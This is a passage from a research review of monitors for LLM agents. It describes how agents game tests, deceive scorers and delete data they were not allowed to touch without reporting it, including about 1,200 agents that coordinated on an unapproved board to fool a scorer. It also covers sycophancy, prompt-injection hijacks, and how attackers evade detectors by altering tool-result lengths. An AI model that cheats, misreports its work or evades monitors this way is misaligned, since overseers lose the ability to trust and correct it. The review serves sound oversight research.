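The runs came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. A run counts as successful if the database ends up in the right state. The detector uses the model's activations just before each action, a list of d numbers called h. From the successful runs, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number, and then scores a new step as

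step score = √( Σ ((hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² / d )

This is the Mahalanobis distance without the correlations, divided by √d so that a typical trusted step scores about 1. A run's score is its highest step score, and the threshold is the score that 10% of the successful runs exceed.

The main test had 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded. The researchers never scored a successful run against a reference that contained it. They compared several signals:

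| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Tool sequences not found in successful runs | 0.62 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another language model's estimate that the run failed | 0.43 |

Activations gave the best results, but counting steps came fairly close. After the researchers removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.68. Length is also an unreliable guide, since failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones but failed retail runs were slightly shorter.

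The text signal depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a separate comparison, its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when an open model did. The AUROC for activations was 0.78 with GPT-4o and 0.81 with the open model. A monitor that works well with one simulated customer may therefore do much worse with another, or with real customers.

Many of the failures included a tool error, which is a visible sign of trouble. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with such an error, 73 failures and 62 successes remained, and the AUROC for activations was only 0.62 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). They consider this the fair figure to report for failures with no visible sign. On arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across seven combinations of task and model.

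### How good the reference has to be

Nine out of ten runs in the main test failed, so a monitor that learned from all of them would have treated failure as normal. Learning only from successful runs avoided this. Monitoring activations worked about as well when the reference set included some failures. In a smaller collection with 21 successes, Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until 30% of the reference set was failures. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 for activations but fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for text.

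The researchers explain that failed runs barely change the average activations because most of their steps are normal. The text signal represents each run as a whole, so every failed run shifts its reference. The researchers did not test a reference made up mostly of failed runs.

Labels hardly improved detection. An equally weighted combination of activations, text and tool errors had an AUROC of 0.859, and using labeled failures to choose the weights raised it to 0.862. A classifier trained directly on the activations did worse than the distance score (0.79 compared with 0.84). It had few successful runs to learn from, so more labeled data might change the result.

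The combined detector caught 63% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%. A quarter of its alerts are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human reviewers, not replace them. Ranking can still save reviewers a lot of work. Out of 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the detector would flag 127 runs, including 32 of the failures, while a random selection of 127 runs would include about six.

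A reviewer also needs to know which step to check, and a monitor's ability to find it is easy to overrate. On three collections where agents mostly gave up, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues noticed that models often picked the right step without identifying the error, so they also required a rough description of the error. Their classifier met both conditions in 54% of cases, and untrained models did so in less than 10%.

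### When attacks are rare

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied runs in which an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read, such as an email, to redirect it. They first audited eleven published evaluations of agent monitors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six did not test on data from a second source, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a detection threshold, such as AUROC.

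The researchers then ran their own tests on the 12,536 runs in *AgentDrift*, which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They trained five detectors on labeled runs:

- The behavioral detector uses ten features that don't name any tools, such as the number of steps and the length of the results.
- The combined detector adds a count for each known tool.
- The sequence detector is a neural network that reads the tool names in order and also uses the behavioral features.
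- The embedding detector converts the text of each step into a list of numbers with a pretrained model.
- The word detector uses the frequencies of words and word pairs in the whole run.

Each detector's threshold was set to flag 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, and only 7.6% of those alerts would be correct. The sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936, and 24% of its alerts would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 were hijacked, the share of correct alerts from the combined detector would fall to 0.4%.

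Precision also depended on the kind of harmless runs in the test. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those the benchmark's designers made to resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack rate is given and the harmless runs are described.

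### Why unfamiliar tools break a detector

An organization's agents may use tools that never appeared in a detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of the tool names during testing. These are the results with all tools familiar and with none familiar:

| Detector | AUROC, all familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
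|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.88 | 0.79 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.94 | 0.67 | 5% | 74% |
| Sequence, trained with some names hidden | 0.94 | 0.79 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

Without the special training in the last row, the ranking of the detectors reversed completely. The behavioral detector went from worst to best because it had never used tool names. The rankings crossed somewhere between 78% and 48% familiar tool calls, so the more complex detectors had lost their advantage by the time about half the tools were new.

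The combined detector can wrongly count the absence of a familiar tool as evidence of an attack. Suppose the training runs use a calendar tool twice on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and each standard deviation of extra calendar use lowers the suspicion score by 0.8. A run at a company without that calendar has zero calls, which is two standard deviations below average, so its score rises by 1.6.

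In the real detector, the missing tools together added about 1.7 to 1.9 to the logarithm of the odds of an attack, which multiplies the odds by five to seven. Every run from an unfamiliar domain got the same increase, so many harmless runs crossed the threshold. The ranking also got worse, because the detector had learned its weights for the behavioral features in combination with the tool counts, and those weights worked less well once the counts were uninformative. The constant increase alone could not have changed the ranking.

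The sequence detector replaces every unfamiliar tool name with the same "unknown" symbol. This symbol never occurred in training, so the network hadn't learned how to respond to it. The researchers therefore randomly replaced 20% of the tool names with the symbol during training, which taught the network to rely on other information when a name was missing. This did not hurt performance when all the tools were familiar, and it kept the false-positive rate low when none were. The detector still ranked runs slightly less well than the behavioral detector, because hiding names in training doesn't give the network any information about what a new tool does.

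The synthetic runs are an extreme case because the five domains have no tools in common. In a similar test on recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark, the combined detector did not consistently score lower than the behavioral one.

A threshold can fail in a new domain even when the detector has no untrained inputs. The embedding detector processes a new tool name as text, and its AUROC stayed above 0.90 when the researchers left each domain out of training in turn. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the domains, and its true-positive rate fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. Operators therefore have to check the threshold on runs from their own system.

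A monitor that learns only from normal runs has a different problem with new tools. If no trusted run used a tool, its count has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, so a single call is infinitely many standard deviations from the mean. If the designers assume a small standard deviation instead, the first call will probably trigger an alert. If they leave the tool out of the features, the monitor will ignore it. Adding trusted runs that use the tool would help, much as adding a few harmless Swahili examples fixed the false alarms on that language.

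### From one benchmark to another

To test whether their detectors had learned something general about hijacking, Abbasi and colleagues applied them to AgentDojo. It contains recorded runs of five commercial models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones, and compared detectors trained on the synthetic runs with detectors trained on other AgentDojo tasks:

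| Detector | AUROC on synthetic runs | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on synthetic runs | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Combined | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Sequence | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Embedding | 0.998 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Word | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo after training on the synthetic runs. The last column shows that the AgentDojo records contain usable information, so the detectors failed because of what they had learned.

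The word detector's results help explain this. A detector can do extremely well on either the synthetic benchmark or AgentDojo by learning how the benchmark was built. In the synthetic benchmark, each category of run followed its own template. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs but only 5% of the hijacked ones. Removing all digits made almost no difference, because many other words also identified the category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so simply searching for those phrases gave an AUROC of 0.998.

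The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, models, attacks and definition of a successful hijack, and the researchers can't tell which difference matters most. Smaller differences can matter too. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, by Abbasi and colleagues, reports that AUROC can be up to 25.8 percentage points higher when training and test runs come from the same tasks than when they come from separate tasks.

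The same concern applies to monitors that learn only from normal runs. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on harmless runs from one dataset and tested it on three others, a harder test than most. But Abbasi and colleagues note that the harmful and harmless test runs came from different sources, so the monitor may have been partly detecting the source.

### Judging actions against the user's request

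A monitor can also compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, gives a language model the original request and the steps taken so far, and prompts it to judge whether the newest step serves a goal the user never set. It has no baseline of past runs, so an unusual action is acceptable if it serves the request. The model's input also leaves out the tools' results, so it never includes any text an attacker planted in them.

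Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.93 with either model, far above that of any detector trained on the synthetic runs. On the synthetic runs, its AUROC was 0.86 with Llama and 0.82 with Claude, both below the combined detector's. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo before release, so the AgentDojo scores may be somewhat too high.

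AlignmentCheck was also better at distinguishing successful attacks from attempts that the agent ignored. It flagged 21% of the failed attempts with Llama and 6% with Claude, compared with 31% for a word detector trained on AgentDojo. The word detector mostly detected that an attack was present, whether or not the agent had obeyed it.

However, good ranking again did not lead to reliable alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of the harmless ones, so at a 2% attack rate fewer than 10% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude, it flagged only 4% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, so about 32% of its alerts would be correct at the same attack rate. But it flagged 31% of the harmless synthetic runs, where only 5% of its alerts would be correct. The usefulness of the alerts therefore depends on both the language model and the kind of work the agents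 do.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides further evidence for judging a run against its task. In the first test, attackers used only legitimate tools and routine operations to steal data, delete logs or keep access to a system. The researchers measured each step in nine ways with three language models, and the best of the 27 combinations had an AUROC of 0.73. When they had a language model rate whether the agent was staying within its role, pursuing the user's goal and relying on proper evidence, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99.

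They also built a monitor that updates such ratings during a run. To check that it used the task, they replaced each user's request with a different one and left the run unchanged. The scores rose as they should, separating mismatched pairs from matched ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96. With its two larger language models, the monitor flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs in each of three settings. If 2% of runs were bad, a 4.2% false-alarm rate would mean that only about a third of alerts were correct, even if the monitor caught every bad run.

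A language model can judge a run only by what the record shows. In the silent-failure test, the model that did worse than chance had to say whether a run had failed, but that depended on the contents of the database, not on the record. Some tasks required no change to the database, so a successful run could end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one.

### Harm and attackers that recordings leave out

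He and colleagues also studied agents that seem to check their work but leave part of the task undone, rely on weak evidence or continue after the task is complete. The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and true-positive rate, ranged from 0% to 98% across nine combinations of setting and language model, with a median of 18%. The monitor did best on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether the task is complete. In financial and clinical tasks, agents mostly read and reason, so careful checking and empty checking can leave the same record. He and colleagues conclude that a monitor with access to only the request and the visible record cannot reliably distinguish them.

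Harm may also occur in parts of the system that the log doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues cite research in which private information leaked through messages between agents even though the final output contained none of it. Monitors also depend on the log being genuine. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't forge an agent's identity or tamper with the records.

Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new monitor as a real attacker might. The behavioral features that Abbasi and colleagues used relied heavily on the length of the tools' results, which an attacker partly controls. When the researchers altered those lengths in the hijacked runs, the combined detector's true-positive rate fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector's fell from 68% to 0%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still have fooled the agent. Of the eleven evaluations they audited, only one included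 attackers who adapted to the monitor. In their benchmarks, the agents were following an outsider's instructions, so the results don't show how well the detectors would catch an agent that was itself trying to avoid detection.

Recorded runs also don't show how common harmful runs are in real use, because the benchmark's designers choose the share of harmful runs it contains. Researchers can use the precision formula to calculate precision at any assumed prevalence, but a small collection of harmless runs limits how precisely they can measure a low false-positive rate. If a monitor raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 392 harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.8%. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 is harmful, about 12% of the alerts would be correct, even if the monitor missed nothing. Researchers would need about 3,000 representative harmless runs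 without a false alarm to show that at least half of the alerts would be correct.

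## Surveys of errors and misbehavior shared across AI models

An operator without verified runs can still compare an agent with its peers, but this works only if the peers don't share its faults. Suppose ten copies of an agent estimate how long the same parcel will take to arrive. The correct answer is 10 days. A fault in the underlying model adds 5 days to every estimate, and each copy also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 day. The ten estimates might be

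13.5, 13.7, 14.3, 14.7, 15.0, 15.0, 15.4, 15.7, 16.2, 16.5

The ten estimates average 15.0, with a standard deviation of about 1. No estimate is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 standard deviations flags none of them. If the monitor measured distance from the correct answer instead, it would flag all ten, because even the closest estimate is 3.5 standard deviations away.

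A little algebra shows why more copies wouldn't help:

estimate = correct answer + shared error + own random error

estimate − average of all estimates = own random error − average random error

The shared error cancels out, along with the correct answer. With a thousand copies, the average would be more precise but still close to 15. Ten sound agents could produce the same numbers for a parcel that really takes 15 days, so no statistical method can distinguish the two situations using the estimates alone.

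### How much bad data a median can take

Often only some of the peers have the fault, so the choice of method matters. The *breakdown point* of a statistic is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the statistic as far as they like. Replacing one value is enough to do this to an average. For example, if one of 11 agents answers a million days, the average is over 90,000 days.

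The median has a breakdown point of about one half. With 11 estimates, the median is the sixth in sorted order. If five agents answer a million and the other six answer about 10, the median is still about 10. If one more agent answers a million, the median becomes a million. Once the shifted estimates are a majority, the median must be one of them, and the sound agents look unusual.

Other rules for combining answers share this weakness with the median. If half the agents answer 10 and half answer 15, either half could be the faulty one. The answers are the same in both cases, so a rule that chooses 10 will be right in one case and wrong in the other.

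### Different models, same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used more than 350 models to test whether the problem can be solved by choosing peers from different companies, since those models have different training data and designs. They used the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on many correct answers.

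| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HELM, an average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed, so a monitor that flags disagreements between two models would miss those errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though neither company has publicly described a connection between the models.

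Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers' regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, rising to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the link with accuracy. When the key is wrong, accurate models tend to agree on the right answer, and the researchers count that as a shared error.

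Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since some applicants fit a job poorly, but the models' rankings were not independent.

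Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 1%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. Independent models would score 0. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

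The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Both surveys found that similarity rose with accuracy, though they used different measures. They date from 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

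### When the judge makes the same mistake

Shared errors also affect AI judges, which many developers use to check other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, although the smaller model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B as correct, compared with that model's multiple-choice score of 51%.

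Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated nearly every model less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Judges also underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. A trusted set approved by an AI judge may therefore contain the errors the judge can't recognize. Goel and colleagues caution that they showed only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

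### Errors that a model repeats

A model's own answers can also serve as peers. A common way to look for factual errors is to ask the model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures this agreement by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If 12 of 15 answers have one meaning and the other three share another, the result is 0.50. If all 15 have the same meaning, the result is 0, the best possible score.

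Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that pass this check. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further random samples all meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing and sometimes worse.

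Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognize a model's errors from its activations, then combined them with classifiers that used another model's activations on the same answers. When they trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, adding the second model's classifiers raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The classifiers needed labeled examples of right and wrong answers, so the gain didn't come only from comparing the two models.

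The researchers tried this because self-consistent errors rarely overlapped between models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement on HELM, which counts only questions that both models got wrong. If, for every 100 of Qwen's self-consistent errors, Llama got only 16 of the questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer as Qwen to 60% of those 16, the overlap would be 9.6%. A second model is useful mainly because it often answers correctly, so it helps much less on questions that neither model can answer.

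### When most runs involve cheating

Models can also share misbehavior. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

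OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Faisal reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a baseline built from unlabeled runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on these tasks, cheating would be normal behavior. This is an inference from the rates, because Gray Swan did not test any anomaly detectors.

To see how much the rate matters, suppose a monitor computes one number for each run. Honest runs average 0 and cheating runs average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags any run more than 3 away from the median of all runs:

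| Model with this cheating rate | Share of runs with cheating | Median | Honest runs flagged | Cheating runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.3% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 96% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2.9 | 47% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4.2 | 88% | 1.5% |

The monitor still works well when nearly a fifth of the runs involve cheating. When more than half do, it flags mostly honest runs. The example favors the monitor, since real cheating may not differ so clearly from honest work on anything the monitor measures.

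The measured rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. Grok 4.7's true rate could easily be below 50%. Any model's rate in an operator's own work may also differ from its rate in 25 test scenarios.

An operator could compare one model's runs with those of a model that rarely cheats, but this would also flag harmless differences between the two. A reference model that never cheats would also be hard to find. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

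Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

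In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A monitor that compares each agent with its neighbors would therefore be comparing it with the agents most likely to share its fault. Comparing it with agents elsewhere in the network would work better until the cheating spread to them.

In July 2026, something similar happened outside a planned experiment. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test, and posting on the board was ordinary behavior among them.

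### An update that reached every user

When a company updates a popular chatbot, it changes the model for all users at once. OpenAI did this on April 24 and 25, 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they shared one default personality. Comparing two users' conversations that weekend would have revealed little, because both were talking to the same altered model.

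*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several checks that OpenAI ran before the release. The company's standard tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of users who still had the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI went ahead with the release because it gave more weight to the test results and user data than to the testers' impressions.

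The user trial had a sound reference, the earlier version, but OpenAI judged the results by signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that flatters people can do well on those. The update had also added such ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because training and testing relied partly on the same flawed measure, a high score in the trial was poor evidence that training had gone well.

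By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

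### References from outside the population

A *small trusted set* of verified cases can reveal errors that the peers share. In the parcel example, a single delivery with a known date would expose the 5-day error. An operator would need about 36 verified deliveries to detect a shared error of half a day, if the threshold for detection is three times the uncertainty of the average. The set also has to include the situations in which the fault appears. If the fault affects one parcel in 1,000, the 36 deliveries have only about a 4% chance of including an affected one.

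A few trusted examples can also make a much larger, mostly bad dataset usable. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant, 2017) studies data of which only a share α is good and the rest can be anything. When α is below one half, no method can guarantee a single correct answer. Under suitable conditions, however, an algorithm can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, an approach called *list-decodable learning*. The list needs about 1/α entries because the data might consist of that many equally large groups, any of which could be the good one.

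For a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs, the fraction of good data, α, is 0.372, and the list might have two entries, the typical honest run at 0 and the typical cheating run at 5. A single run verified as honest would be closer to the right entry than to the wrong one more than 99% of the time. The method gets weaker as good data becomes scarcer. At α = 1%, the list may have about 100 entries, and the guaranteed upper limit on error is roughly five times as large as at α = 25%. If every peer has the fault, as with the ten parcel estimates, α is 0 and the list need not contain a correct answer.

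Comparing a model with its earlier versions works when a fault arrives suddenly. A user with saved answers could probably have used Gao and colleagues' statistical test to detect the April update. The comparison misses faults the earlier version already had, including any it passed on through training data, and can miss gradual shifts.

The remaining option is to use a *standard that doesn't come from the population*. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating however many other models do the same. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, takes this approach to sycophancy. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships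 and 38% of those about spirituality.

Someone has to think of a standard and then test models against it. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but no release test measured it. Applying a standard well also takes effort. Kouremetis notes that one earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of records, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The newer study audited 1,518 runs of the same benchmark individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successes under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models, so closer reading may explain only part of the difference.

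## Evidence from systems in use on legitimate behavior that gets flagged

Monitors miss harmful faults when those faults are common. They also flag harmless behavior, and these false alarms have long discouraged organizations from using them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why anomaly detectors for computer networks were so popular with researchers but rarely used on real networks.

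One reason was that normal traffic varies widely. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change sharply within a short time, even when nobody is attacking. Errors also do more harm than they do in an online shop, where a customer can ignore a bad book recommendation. Every false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Finally, a high anomaly score doesn't show whether unusual traffic is an attack, a problem that Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The answer often depends on local rules, since the same file-sharing program may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank.

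Some current designs add a step that interprets unusual behavior to try to tell whether it is legitimate. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. Fast statistical models first pick out unusual sessions from an agent's logs. The next layer assesses the agent's intent in those sessions to distinguish complex but legitimate business tasks from unauthorized actions, and produces a verdict with a written explanation. The last layer examines individual tool calls.

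An analyst who uses this service gets an explanation rather than just a score. But the overview gives no error rates, and a harmful session that the statistical layer rates as ordinary never reaches the later layers. The service also works from logs, outside the agent's workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't block an action either.

### Why small groups attract more alerts

A monitor can flag one group of people more often than another even if both behave equally well. Suppose a bank measures how late in the day its customers make payments. On its scale, people who work days average 0 and people who work nights average 3. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and fraud is equally rare in both. The bank flags the 5% of customers who are farthest from the overall average:

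| Night workers' share of customers | Day workers flagged | Night workers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 83% |

The overall average is close to the larger group's average, so members of the smaller group are already far from it. When one customer in ten works nights, night workers account for almost nine in ten alerts. If fraud has nothing to do with payment times, the bank catches 5% of it, no more than it would by picking customers at random. But about 89% of the fraud it catches is by night workers, so a classifier trained on those cases could learn to flag them even more often.

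Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FairOD*, showed this effect with simulated data on two groups. As they increased the size of one group relative to the other, the smaller group's anomaly scores rose and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. Leaving group membership out of the data may not help, because other features, such as postal code, can correlate with it.

The problem remains when a detector compares each person only with their nearest neighbors. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, imagine a dataset of 75% men and 25% women in which people of the same sex tend to have similar records. An unusual woman has fewer women near her than an equally unusual man has men near him. More of her nearest neighbors are therefore men, whose records are less similar to hers, so she gets a higher score than he does. Conversely, the detector can miss unusual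 members of a small group if the group forms a very tight cluster.

FairOD corrects for group size while training the detector, which is an autoencoder. The training minimizes

α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × departure from the original ranking within each group

The correlation term pushes the groups toward equal flag rates. Flagging 5% of each group at random would also achieve that, so the ranking term keeps the people who score as most unusual within their group on an ordinary detector near the top of the ranking. FairOD needs to know each person's group only during training. Flagging the top 5% of each group separately would be simpler, but the operator would have to use each person's group to make the decision, which is illegal in many settings.

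The researchers tested FairOD on six datasets, including credit records, where the smaller group was people aged 25 or under, and tweets, where it was those in an African-American dialect. Flag rates became almost equal across groups on average, and the ranking within each group stayed close to the original.

Deepak P and Abraham argue that even if groups really differ, the inconvenience of suspicion should fall on them in proportion to their size, because people don't choose their sex or ethnicity. Their argument is about how to distribute the harm from errors, but equal flag rates can also add errors. Suppose 18 of 900 people in one group and 6 of 100 in another are committing fraud. A monitor that flags 5% of each group flags 45 people in the first and 5 in the second. Even with a perfect ranking, it wrongly flags 27 people in the larger group and misses one fraudster in the smaller.

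A detector with equal flag rates can also be less accurate for one group than another, because it might flag mostly real fraudsters in one and pick people at random in the other. Shekhar and colleagues would prefer the detector to catch the same share of fraudsters in each group, but checking this requires labels. FairOD instead assumes that the original ranking within each group is accurate. If the groups are types of AI agent, the argument about sharing inconvenience doesn't apply, and an operator has less reason to equalize flag rates.

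### Honest clients that look like attackers

In federated learning, the clients that jointly train a model, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data to themselves. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client calculates from its own data how the parameters should change, and the server combines these updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server takes an average, a single malicious client can force any result it wants. They proposed a rule called *Krum* for n clients, of which at most f are malicious:

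1. For each update, calculate the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Apply the update with the lowest score and ignore the others.

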